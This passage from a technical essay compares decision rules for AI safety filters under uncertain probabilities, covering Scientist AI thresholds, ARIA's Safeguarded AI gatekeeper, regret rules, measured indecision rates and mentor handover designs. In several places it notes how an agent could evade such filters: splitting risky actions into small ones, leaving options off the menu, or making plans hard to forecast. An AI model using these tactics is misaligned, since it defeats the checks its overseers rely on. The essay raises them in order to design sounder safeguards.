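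They suggest dividing the overall limit among the answers, either equally or through a running budget. If the limit is a doubling of the odds over 1,000 answers, and the increases in log-odds are additive, each answer may raise the odds by only about 0.07 per cent. Few forecasters could detect such a small change in the odds of a rare event. The increases may also not be additive, for instance if two answers are harmless separately but together complete the instructions for a weapon. The filter may need to know about the first answer to catch the second, and the paper makes the query history an optional part of the context.

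The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both the share and the factor should be small, because the kinds of harm they consider would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. They acknowledge that neither can be calculated directly in practice.

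Both the trigger and the overall limit measure risk relative to abstention, which the paper assumes to be the conservative option. The filter can still work when abstaining carries some risk, because it releases any answer that makes harm less likely. But the paper sets no limit on the total probability of harm. If abstaining on every query would lead to harm with probability 0.3, a limit that allows the odds to double would accept a deployment with a probability of harm of up to 0.46.

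The same weakness appears if a designer applies the rule to an agent's actions. In the earlier storm example, with equal weights on the two theories, the cheaper power line raises the average probability of a blackout from 0.06 to 0.075, and the odds by 27 per cent. Doing nothing is safer under both theories, but a filter with a trigger of ln 2 permits the change even if it saves no money.

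## The rule in the Safeguarded AI gatekeeper

The latest Scientist AI filter averages all its theories into one probability. Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), starts from the view that some unknowns have no defensible probability. Neither the programme's 2024 thesis nor its 2026 successor adopts a decision rule for such cases. Readers have to infer one from the guarantees required in the theses, and some passages support different rules.

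### From world model to verdict

Dalrymple, then the programme's director, described the gatekeeper in the 2024 thesis as three AI components. The first helps human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. The second searches for a proof that an AI system meets the specification in that model, and a separate, formally verified program checks the proof. The third trains the AI system to be easier to verify.

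The world model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Random variables have probabilities, while other variables carry Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), meaning nobody can attach a probability to them. Dalrymple includes both because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, nor even a natural way to define a uniform one. The structures he proposed for combining the two are essentially credal sets, and one of them comes from infra-Bayesianism.

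The guarantee takes this form:

for every plausible initial condition, P(the trajectory is unsafe) ≤ *p*

A trajectory is the whole course of events after deployment, so the limit covers everything the AI system does over that period, and an agent gains nothing by splitting a risky action into parts. The proof covers a complete policy in advance, which also avoids the reversals that occur when a worst-case rule is applied afresh after each test.

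An earlier version of the thesis describes a check that runs during operation, a design Dalrymple takes from work on control systems. Before each action, a verifier must certify that a backup controller could very probably still return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over, and the check at the previous step has already established that it can recover. The backup controller therefore serves as the null action. A late proof has the same effect as a veto, so no action stays undecided. However, this filter decides one step at a time, so the sequential objections to worst-case rules apply again.

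### A worst case over one unknown

Suppose an agent asks to move the charging of a town's storage batteries from evening to night. The world model has one random variable, whether demand for electricity surges the next day (probability 0.002), and one unquantified variable, whether an old circuit breaker is faulty. Nobody has grounds for saying how likely a fault is. A blackout occurs if demand surges and the breaker is faulty.

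The probability of a blackout is 0 if the breaker is sound and 0.002 if it is faulty. If θ is the unknown probability that the breaker is faulty, the overall probability of a blackout is 0.002θ, which could be anything from 0 to 0.002. A guarantee that holds for every value of θ must hold for the highest probability, 0.002. This is twenty times the limit of 0.0001, so the filter vetoes the change. An averaging filter would need a value for θ. It would permit the change if θ were 3 per cent and veto it if θ were 10 per cent.

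The largest figure is the upper probability of harm, so the guarantee sets a threshold on that probability. This rule matches Gamma-maximin if the null action has a fixed value and the limit equals the break-even probability. The thesis does not ensure this match, since Dalrymple wants stakeholders to set the limit by deliberating about acceptable risk.

### Counting only the harm that the AI causes

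The thesis also contains a sample specification, which the earlier version gives as a formula. In words, Dalrymple requires that:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, but would not if the AI did nothing) < 0.0001

The formula resolves the unknowns the same way in both cases it compares, which can change the verdict on the batteries. If blackouts don't depend on when the batteries charge, a surge and a faulty breaker would cause the same blackout without the agent's change. The AI then causes no harm whether the breaker is sound or faulty, and the filter permits the change.

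Like maximality, this specification compares acting with doing nothing under one theory at a time. But maximality vetoes an action only if it is worse than doing nothing under every theory, while an action fails the specification if it causes too much harm under any theory. If the action never prevents harm and the limit equals the break-even probability, the filter permits exactly what maximality permits and vetoes everything that maximality leaves undecided.

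The formula does not count harm that the AI prevents. Suppose an AI system for dispatching ambulances would lower the probability that a delay kills a patient from 0.002 to 0.001 per call, and that half of the patients who die under the new system would have survived under the old one. The AI then causes a death with probability 0.0005 per call, which is five times the limit, so the filter vetoes the system even though it would halve the number of deaths from delays.

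It is also hard to know who would have survived under the other system, because a trial can measure the two death rates but nobody can observe the same patient under both systems. Given only the rates of 0.002 and 0.001, the probability that the AI causes a death could be anything from 0 to 0.001. A filter that has to allow for every possibility must use 0.001, which is ten times the limit.

### Minimax weighted expected regret

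ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a later version of the thesis, cites minimax weighted expected regret after its sample specification. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed this decision rule in 2012. Dalrymple names no other decision rule in the 2024 thesis and cites this one as further reading, without applying it to the gatekeeper. This version also adds regret calculations and "adversarial minimisation" to the operations that the specification language should support.

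An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its value and the value of the best option on the menu in that state. Its expected regret under a distribution is the average of those differences. Each distribution also has a weight between 0 and 1, and the most credible has a weight of 1. The rule chooses the option that minimises this quantity:

the largest value, over all distributions, of weight × expected regret

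Suppose the repair example has only two options, repairing A and waiting, and the set contains only the distributions *p* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.75, each with weight 1. If the fault is in A, waiting yields 0.6 less than repairing A. If it is in B, repairing A yields 0.4 less than waiting.

| Option | Expected regret at *p* = 0.25 | Expected regret at *p* = 0.75 | Largest expected regret | Lower expectation |
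|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Wait | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The agent should make the repair under the regret rule but wait under Gamma-maximin. Gamma-maximin ranks the options only by how badly each might turn out, while the regret rule also counts what the agent gives up by waiting when the fault is in A.

Adding the repair of B to the menu changes the regret rule's choice from repairing A to waiting. Some repair is now worth 1 wherever the fault is, so waiting always has a regret of 0.6, while each repair has an expected regret of up to 0.75. An agent that wanted to repair A could therefore secure that choice by leaving the repair of B off the menu. Gamma-maximin can't be manipulated this way, because its ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available.

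The rule gives more weight to theories that predict well. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability its theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. In the log-file example, the server records were 49 times more likely under the idle-files theory than under the backup theory. If both theories start with a weight of 1, the backup theory's weight falls to 1/49.

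With a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of 1,000, the deletion's largest weighted regret falls from about 20 to about 0.5 once the engineers see the records. The largest weighted regret for doing nothing stays at about 1, so the rule vetoes the deletion beforehand and permits it afterwards. Gamma-maximin, applied to the same two theories, vetoes it both times.

A weakness of the rule is that it does not add the weights of different theories together. Suppose thirty theories each have a weight of 0.04 and put the probability of data loss at 0.02. No single theory has enough weight to stop the deletion, so the regret rule still permits it. An average with weights in the same proportions gives a harm probability of about 0.011, eleven times the threshold in that example.

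The sample specification is closely related to regret, although the thesis does not describe the connection. Suppose harm to one person is worth −1 and everything else 0, and the menu contains only acting and doing nothing. The regret of acting is then 1 exactly when acting leads to harm that doing nothing would have avoided. For one person, the specification therefore limits the expected regret of acting. Halpern and Leung's rule would compare this with the regret of doing nothing, which the specification leaves out.

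The three rules give different verdicts in the earlier grid example, where a local power cut lowered the probability of a wider blackout from 10 per cent to 1 under one theory and raised it from zero to 9 under the other. Suppose that, under the first theory, the cut prevents some blackouts and causes none. Gamma-maximin permits the cut, as before. The regret rule with equal weights ranks the two options equally, because each has a maximum expected regret of 0.09. The sample specification vetoes the cut because, under the second theory, it causes a blackout 9 per cent of the time.

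Other parts of the thesis use single probabilities. In the earlier version, Dalrymple wanted stakeholders to decide on each deployment "to assure that benefits exceed risks in expectation", which is an expected-value test. The later version still has stakeholders decide but drops this phrase. In an appendix on international competition, Dalrymple derives a "least confident" probability of 50 per cent for an AI accident, instead of the range that a credal set would have left.

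### Sets of world models and levels of verification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper that set out the wider framework, also doesn't specify a decision rule. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee based on a single world model, a set of world models or a distribution over them. A set without weights suggests a worst-case rule, while a distribution allows averaging. The definition can therefore cover both the gatekeeper and a filter that uses a single posterior.

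Under the definition, the world model should also overapproximate the possible effects where feasible, including everything that might happen even if it also includes things that cannot. ARIA gives its theory teams a similar task. Overapproximation is safe under a worst-case rule but can lead to extra vetoes.

The paper also grades methods of verification. The 2024 thesis aimed for levels V7 to V9, which Dalrymple summarises as follows.

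| Level | Method |
|---|---|
| V7 | Coherent probabilistic reasoning, combined with an adversarial search for the worst resolution of the unquantified variables |
| V8 | Estimates of the probabilities by a trained neural network, with practical bounds on its error after a finite amount of computation |
| V9 | Sound upper bounds on the probability of violating the specification, with some form of proof certificate |

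All three methods can work with an upper-probability threshold, but their errors differ. Suppose a model has twenty unknowns like the circuit breaker, each with two possible states. That makes over a million combinations. If just one leads to disaster, a search that tries 10,000 at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. An adversarial search should do better, but the highest probability it finds may still be below the true upper probability. A V7 filter can therefore permit an action that the rule would veto.

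If the world model is right, a V9 bound can be too high but never too low, so any mistaken decision is an unnecessary veto. At V8, the designer can add the maximum error to the estimate before comparing it with the limit. With a limit of 0.0001 and a maximum error of 0.00002, an estimate of 0.00007 passes and an estimate of 0.00009 does not.

Dalrymple originally wanted only sound bounds. The later version of the thesis also allows estimates that incorporate adversarial training and are guaranteed to become correct as computation increases without limit. This guarantee does not bound the error at the time the filter has to decide.

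### The programme's change of direction

ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work that was meant to reach these levels. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann explains that AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million intended for that work into mathematical tools that help AI agents produce formally verified software, models and control systems. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and a planned second round on physical systems such as power grids will not go ahead. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann has succeeded him as programme director.

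In the new thesis, Ammann still wants the elements of the old rule: models with both probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty, and limits on harm relative to doing nothing. She also describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. But she names no decision rule and does not mention regret.

Cybersecurity makes the choice of rule less pressing for now. A typical proof about software shows that no input can make a program break a given property. The proof uses no probabilities, and a single bad input is enough for the program to fail. This is the simplest form of the worst-case rule, and it suits cybersecurity because an attacker can look for that input and use it. The choice will matter more if the programme extends its methods from deterministic models to probabilistic and then imprecise ones, as Ammann hopes.

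### Combining unknowns without losing track of them

Some of the programme's continuing theoretical work affects what a worst-case rule decides. In an appendix to the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple lists an obstacle that participants raised at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023. The standard ways of combining random and unquantified choices can give results that depend on the order of two steps, even when neither step uses the other's result. The participants asked whether naming the variables could solve this.

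Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, adopted that solution. Each unquantified choice has a name, and two steps that use the same name share the same unknown.

If both branches of the model share one unknown *p*, the coin flip between repairs, A on heads and B on tails, repairs the wrong part with probability ½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = 0.5. If each branch has its own unknown, the worst case sets *p* to 0.25 after heads and 0.75 after tails, and the upper probability of harm rises to 0.75. A filter with a limit of 0.6 would permit the coin flip under the first model and veto it under the second.

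Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their bounds are never wider than those of an older method, the convex powerset of distributions, and can be narrower. Dalrymple had suggested the convex powerset as one of the possible structures for the world model. It allows the unknown to depend on the coin's result, as if Grünwald and Halpern's bookie could move after seeing that result, whereas a shared name requires the bookie to move first.

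The clause about doing nothing also requires shared names. To apply it, the filter must run the world model twice, once with the agent's action and once without. If each run has its own circuit breaker, the worst case can combine a faulty breaker in the first run with a sound one in the second. Moving the battery charging then appears to cause a blackout with probability 0.002, and the filter vetoes a harmless change. If both runs share one named breaker, that probability is zero.

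The programme funded *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025), which gives equations for reasoning about a variant of this model and shows how to add conditioning on evidence. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) then built a small programming language that computes the bounds. In one of their examples, a robot tries to move forward twice, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot ends up halfway with a probability between 0.18 and 0.48. If halfway is the middle of a busy road, a worst-case filter has to use the upper bound, 0.48.

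The language finds exact bounds by trying both extremes of every unknown, so each additional unknown doubles the work. It also offers two faster methods. Interval arithmetic gives bounds that always contain the exact ones but are sometimes much too wide, because it can treat one unknown used in several places as several separate unknowns. For one program with an expected score of exactly 0, it returns a range from −5 to 5. Gradient descent adjusts the unknowns step by step towards the worst case, but it can stop too early and give bounds that are too narrow. A filter could use interval arithmetic as a first screen, since any action that passes with the wide bounds would also pass with the exact ones.

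The language supplies bounds, but a designer still has to choose the rule that turns them into a verdict. The language conditions each extreme case on the evidence separately and discards only the cases that the evidence makes impossible. A worst-case filter built on it could therefore still suffer from dilation, and a theory that predicted the evidence badly would keep its full influence. Halpern and Leung's weights would reduce that influence, and a designer could update them using the probability of the evidence under each case, which the language already calculates.

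## How often actions stay undecided, and what a filter does with them

The filters in the last two sections always reach a verdict. The 2026 Scientist AI filter compares one number with a threshold, and in the Safeguarded AI design a proof that arrives too late has the same effect as a veto. A filter that uses E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance can fail to reach a verdict. Its designer needs to estimate roughly how often that will happen and decide what the filter does next.

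### Survivors on one menu

Provably, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Troffaes's coin example, which has six bets and a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, shows how much the rules' lists of surviving options can differ.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected value | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
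| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | None |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Interval dominance |

E-admissibility keeps three bets, maximality four and interval dominance five. Gamma-maximin keeps only bet 5, the one maximal bet that E-admissibility rejects. Troffaes doubts that bet 5 should count as optimal, because choosing bet 2 with probability 20 per cent and bet 3 otherwise is better, with an expected value of 2.4 whatever the probability of heads.

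The number of bets each rule keeps depends on the evidence. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, maximality and interval dominance would both keep all six bets, and E-admissibility would keep four. If it lay between 0.45 and 0.60, every rule would keep only bet 3.

A surviving action is undecided only if the null action also survives. Suppose bet 5 is the null action, an agent may propose any of the other five bets, and the filter applies each rule to all six.

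| Rule | Permitted | Vetoed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| E-admissibility | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximality | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Interval dominance | 0 | 1 | 4 |

E-admissibility leaves nothing undecided here because it rejects the null action. If the filter compares each proposal only with bet 5, E-admissibility loses that advantage, and all three set-valued rules veto bet 4 and leave the other four undecided.

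### How the rate depends on the width of the range

When a filter checks one action at a time against a safe null action, the share of undecided actions depends on how many forecasts have ranges that include the caution threshold, C. Suppose, as an invented example, that the central estimates of harm are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a million to one in ten, and that C is 0.001. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, the filter cannot decide any action with an estimate between 0.0001 and 0.01. That range covers two of the five factors of ten in the population, so 40 per cent of actions stay undecided. The share is about 19 per cent with a factor of 3 and 80 per cent with a factor of 100.

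Halving the undecided share therefore takes a large improvement in forecasting, from a factor of 10 to a factor of about 3.2.

A real agent's proposals would probably include far more routine actions. Suppose 95 per cent of them have estimates below 0.0001 and the other 5 per cent are spread evenly from there to 0.1. With a factor of 10, only about 3.3 per cent of all actions are undecided, but they make up two thirds of those with estimates of 0.0001 or more. If undecided actions turn up independently, a 20-step task has about an even chance of being interrupted by at least one.

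### Measured rates in language models

The most direct measurements come from question answering. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built credal sets from three open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each model they trained five adapters, small add-ons that change its behaviour, using different settings and resampled data. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that the five adapters give it. The system commits to an answer only if interval dominance eliminates every alternative. Otherwise it presents the surviving answers.

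The next table gives the share of questions on which the system did not commit, as a range across the three models. For the last column, the researchers replaced or altered the evidence supplied with each question.

| Task | Undecided, sound evidence | Undecided, corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with a supporting fact | 8 to 13% | 29 to 35% |
| Free answers about a passage (CoQA) | 52 to 69% | 92 to 96% |
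| Free answers to trivia, with a passage | 94 to 99% | 99 to 100% |
| Free answers to trivia, from memory | 54 to 76% | not tested this way |

On a harder multiple-choice test that the adapters had not been trained for, the undecided share was 11 to 27 per cent. Committed answers were usually right, with accuracy of at least 89 per cent in every task when the evidence was sound.

The answers the system would have picked in the third row were right 76 to 86 per cent of the time, so its indecision there did not reflect near-total ignorance. Much of the indecision came from the search. The adapters formatted their answers differently, and most of their probability fell on completions that the search never wrote out. The system adds this unexplored probability to the upper bound of every answer, so one answer can almost never dominate the others. Leaving it out on CoQA would have raised the share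 of committed answers for one model from 40 to 66 per cent, but lowered their accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent. A high rate of indecision can therefore reflect the forecaster's computing limits as well as gaps in its evidence.

The rate of indecision also depends on the number of adapters, because each new one can only widen the bounds. In a test of only the first word or word fragment of the answer, one model was undecided on 61 per cent of questions with two adapters and 73 per cent with five. A rate of indecision therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many theories are in the set.

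Manchingal and colleagues also ran a Gamma-maximin rule on the same free-answer questions. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −κ and abstaining scores 0, this rule answers when the lower probability of being correct is at least κ/(1 + κ). At κ = 1, it agreed with interval dominance on at least 98.4 per cent of questions for every model and task. Agreement is guaranteed in one direction, because an answer with a lower probability above one half also wins under interval dominance, since no adapter can give an alternative more than one half. At κ = 4, the Gamma-maximin rule answered only 14 to 18 per cent of the CoQA questions.

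### Credal classifiers

Credal classifiers, which return a set of labels when the evidence does not single one out, have a longer record. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tests, on 30 datasets, a credal classifier that uses interval dominance. The classifier's sets contained the correct label 92 per cent of the time, against at most 82 per cent for the other credal classifiers.

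A classifier could include the right label 100 per cent of the time by always returning every label, so researchers also use scores that give partial credit for a correct but indecisive set. Under one such score, a two-label set that includes the right label earns 0.65, and the new classifier scored 0.80 against 0.79 for an established rival. Under another, the same set earns 0.80, and the new classifier scored 0.83 against the rival's 0.80. The size of the advantage depends on how much the user values an undecided answer, which is also the main thing a filter's designer has to decide.

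Their method also shows how indecision can be low for a bad reason. It treats each rule in a decision tree as a separate piece of evidence, and under its formula for combining evidence, adding a piece can never increase the remaining ignorance. The rules in a deep tree overlap heavily, so combining all of them pushes the ignorance towards zero without any new information. The researchers therefore combine only the final rules in deep trees. In the language models, extra adapters could only increase indecision, because that system combines its sources differently.

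*Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) measures computing time instead, using randomly generated decision problems in which the number of surviving options is fixed in advance. Its experiments therefore cannot show how often indecision arises, but they do show how indecision affects computing time. The paper's algorithm first sorts the options by expected value under one distribution from the credal set. The top option is E-admissible, so it survives without any comparisons, and each other option is compared only with those above it. For 1,000 options, this takes 999 comparisons if one survives and 499,500 if all of them do.

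They also found that screening with interval dominance first sped up one older algorithm but not their own, which was the fastest in every test without the screen. The screen is still valid, but it may not save time. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) extends this work to algorithms for other decision rules.

### From labels to vetoes

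These rates do not transfer directly to an action filter. A filter with C = 0.001 permits an action only if the lower probability of no harm is at least 0.999, which corresponds to κ = 999 in the language-model experiment. Few of the experiment's answers would have met that standard. But most routine actions are far more likely to be harmless than a language model's answer is to be correct, so many might pass easily. The rate for a filter could be higher or lower than any in the table.

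Commitment also measures agreement between forecasters, not safety. Manchingal and colleagues gave their models 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary ones. One model committed on 97 per cent of the harmful requests and 38 per cent of the ordinary ones, because its adapters agreed on refusing. A filter therefore has to compute bounds on the probability of the harm event itself. Forecasters that share a base model can also share its mistakes. On the corrupted CoQA passages, the models still committed to a few answers, but only 22 to 33 per cent of those were right.

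The test questions also differ from an agent's proposals in that nobody chose them to exploit the system. An agent chooses what to propose, so if it learns which kinds of action stay undecided and what the filter does with them, it will propose a different mix.

No published study appears to have run all four rules on the same action filter. The bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues has the most similar setting, but it compared averaging with worst-case filters, some of which rejected almost every action.

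### Caution without indecision

A rule that always decides can be as cautious as one that leaves some actions undecided, if it often chooses the safe option when the probabilities are uncertain. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies Gamma-maximin to a measure of the worst outcomes instead of the average outcome. Its method returns exactly one action for every credal set.

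In one experiment, an agent plans a drive across a grid using a record of how often cars crashed in each cell. The short route crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, and has an expected reward of 20.4. A long detour always returns 14. One agent judged routes by their worst tenth of outcomes, using the single best estimate of each crash probability. It drove into the hazards as long as the record contained no crashes, because its estimate was then zero. The agent that used credal sets never crashed, but it gave up about 30 per cent of the expected reward. Imprecision doesn't explain all of that loss, because the risk measure rejects the short route even when the crash probabilities are known.

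In the same experiment, the range of crash probabilities narrows slowly even when no crashes occur. The credal set contains every crash probability that makes the record at least 15 per cent as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After eight crossings without a crash, the upper probability is 0.21, and after 1,000 it is still about 0.0019. A filter with C = 0.001 would therefore leave an action undecided after 1,000 trials without harm, and would permit it only after about 1,900.

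Löhr and colleagues also simulated a hospital that can send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, carries a loss of 20, and the training data contained very few cases from one group of septic patients. The method reduced the average loss over the worst tenth of decisions from 10.2 to 6.7, and raised the overall average only from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to a single estimate, or to credal sets from an older method, also reduced the worst losses, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care, which made the average loss roughly three times as high. A designer who replaces a set-valued rule with a decisive one should therefore count how often the filter falls back on its safe option.

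### Vetoing or permitting by default

The simplest way to handle undecided actions is to always veto them or always permit them. With a safe null action, vetoing them gives the same verdicts as Gamma-maximin. Permitting them gives the same verdicts as the opposite rule, Gamma-maximax, which ranks options by their upper expectations. A compromise is to decide by the central estimate, which means using a single probability.

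The invented population from earlier shows how much depends on this choice. The last column assumes that the central estimates are correct.

| Treatment of undecided actions | Share of all actions vetoed | Expected harms per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 60% | 0.009 |
| Follow the central estimate | 40% | 0.09 |
| Permit | 20% | 0.87 |

Expected harm is about 100 times higher when the filter permits undecided actions by default than when it vetoes them. If the agent can take 1,000 actions a day, permitting by default leads to nearly one harmful event a day, compared with about one every four months when vetoing by default.

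If the filter permits actions it cannot decide, an agent gains by making its plans hard to forecast, for example by routing an action through unfamiliar software. Vetoing such actions instead rewards the agent for proposing familiar steps and explaining them, which gives designers a reason to veto by default beyond the immediate risk. However, this default is most likely to block new and useful actions, which have short records and wide probability ranges.

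### Asking a person

A filter can instead send undecided actions to a human reviewer. At three minutes each, a reviewer would need 20 hours for the 400 undecided actions among 1,000 proposals, and about an hour and forty minutes for the 33 in the more routine mix. A designer may have to narrow the ranges before human review becomes practical.

Review also helps only if the reviewer has information the filter lacked. The filter could not decide because the evidence fits theories that disagree, and a reviewer with only the same evidence cannot choose between them either. An engineer who knows whether the backup job still reads the log files can immediately decide whether to allow the deletion. A reviewer without such knowledge can still take responsibility for accepting a risk, but that is a value judgment and does not make the forecast less uncertain.

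### Levi's second test

When several options are E-admissible, Levi requires a further test of security, which compares how badly each one could turn out. One measure of security is an option's lower expectation.

In the coin example, the E-admissible bets 1, 2 and 3 have lower expectations of 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28, so the security test selects bet 3. Gamma-maximin selects bet 5, whose lower expectation is 2.35. Levi's theory eliminates bet 5 before it compares worst cases, because bet 5 is not best under any distribution.

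The test is less decisive in the repair example. Both ordinary repairs are E-admissible and have a lower expectation of 0.25, so they tie. The filter can permit either repair, but waiting is already ruled out.

When the menu contains only one proposal and the null action, and the null action has a fixed value, Levi's theory again amounts to vetoing by default. If the rule leaves the choice between repairing A and waiting undecided, both are E-admissible, and the security test selects waiting because its security level is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the repair. Adding the repair of B to the menu still reverses that result, as it does under E-admissibility alone, so a designer who adopts the security test also has to control which options are on the menu.

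### Smaller credal sets for smaller stakes

*Confidence and Decision* (Brian Hill, 2013) suggests choosing the credal set according to the stakes of the decision. In this model, a person has a nested series of sets, from a small one containing only the most credible distributions to a large one that leaves out very little. The person uses a larger set when the stakes are higher. Someone may act on a rough opinion when choosing a restaurant but demand much firmer grounds when choosing an operation.

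In the log-file example, deleting the folder from the company's main server has a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of 1,000. Suppose deleting a similar folder from a test server has a benefit of 0.01 and a possible loss of 10. The break-even probability of harm is 0.001 for both deletions, so an ordinary threshold treats them alike. Under Hill's model, the filter can treat them differently because the stakes differ. For the main server, it could use the full range of defensible priors, from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives a harm probability between 0.0006 and 0.0020 and leaves the deletion undecided. For the test server, it could use only priors between 0.45 and 0.55. The harm probability is then between about 0.0008 and 0.00098, entirely below the threshold, so the filter permits the deletion.

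Using narrower uncertainty ranges for low-stakes actions can considerably reduce the share left undecided. If 80 per cent of actions in the invented population have low stakes, and the filter treats their estimates as uncertain by a factor of 3 instead of 10, the undecided share falls from 40 per cent to about 23 per cent.

The 2024 filter of Bengio and colleagues already has a setting that could do this, a plausibility cut-off that determines how many theories enter the set. A designer could raise the cut-off for trivial actions. Doing so would lose the guarantee that the set very probably contains the true theory, but only for actions where a mistake would do little harm.

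The weak point is how stakes are measured. An agent could split one important action into many small ones so that each is judged against the small set, just as it could to stay under a fixed threshold. To prevent this, the designer would have to assess the stakes of the whole task. Someone must also rank distributions by credibility to decide which belong in the inner sets, and this takes some of the judgement that choosing a prior would have required.

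### Handing control to a mentor

Two theoretical designs for learning agents use mentors who can take over from the agent. Such a mentor needs to know only one safe thing to do, whereas a reviewer who approves actions has to recognise the dangerous ones.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described the first in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps the most probable models of its environment, up to a chosen share of the posterior, and follows the plan with the best worst case over that set, which is Gamma-maximin applied to plans. Without help, such an agent might never try anything new, because some plausible model nearly always predicts disaster. It can therefore defer to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that the designers trust. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability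 of deferring goes to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent also very probably never causes certain kinds of unprecedented event.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design by replacing the set of models with a single prior. Rewards in the real environment lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from an unfamiliar scheme and much to lose.

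Before each step, the agent calculates the value of its best plan. If that value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over at random moments for several steps at a time, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

The value test behaves much like a caution threshold. Suppose L is 1,000, the best plan otherwise earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the only danger is an immediate and permanent drop to −1,000. If *q* is the probability of that drop, the plan is worth 1 − 1,001*q*, which reaches −1 when *q* is about 0.002. The agent averages over its models to find *q*, so this is a posterior predictive rule. But the test applies to the best plan available, so the agent hands over control only when every plan looks bad. If a single action is risky, the agent chooses a different one.

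Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent matches its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if a short computer program could detect an event, the agent's own planning will not bring that event about before a mentor has done so. For example, if no mentor has ever deleted a customer database, and a simple enough program could detect the deletion, the agent will not be the first to delete one. The earlier design had a looser safety bound and no estimate of how quickly the agent catches up with the mentor.

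However, the mentor's share of the work shrinks slowly. In the schedule used for their main theorem, a random handover starts at step *t* with probability *t* to the power −1/3, and each handover's length grows with the logarithm of *t*. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, a handover starts with probability 0.01 after a million steps and lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70 per cent of the time. After a billion steps, the mentor is still in control about 26 per cent of the time. Both designs are also idealised. The 2026 agent builds on a form of Bayesian reasoning that no computer can carry out exactly, and its proofs assume that the true environment is among its models.

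### When doing nothing is dangerous

Vetoing by default is cautious only if the null action is safe. In the Scientist AI filter, the null action is withholding an answer, which is assumed to be safe. An example with the costs from the simulated hospital shows what can go wrong when the null action is unsafe. Suppose an AI system proposes admitting a patient to intensive care, and the null action is to send the patient home. The patient is either healthy or has sepsis, and the probability of sepsis, *q*, is between 0.1 and 0.6.

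| Decision | Cost if healthy | Cost if septic | Expected cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit to intensive care | 8 | 2 | 8 − 6*q* | 4.4 to 7.4 |
| Send home | 0 | 20 | 20*q* | 2 to 12 |

Sending the patient home is better than admitting them if *q* is below about 0.31 and worse if *q* is above that, so maximality, interval dominance and E-admissibility all leave the admission undecided. A filter that vetoes undecided actions would block the admission and send the patient home, with an expected loss of up to 12. Gamma-maximin permits the admission, because the worst expected loss from admitting the patient is 7.4. The two approaches agree when the null action has a fixed value, but they disagree here because the expected loss from sending the patient home depends on *q*.

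Asking a person does not avoid the problem if the null action applies while the filter waits for a reply. For example, a patient who has gone home with sepsis gets worse during the wait. The designer can set a deadline after which the filter compares worst cases, or let a mentor act immediately.

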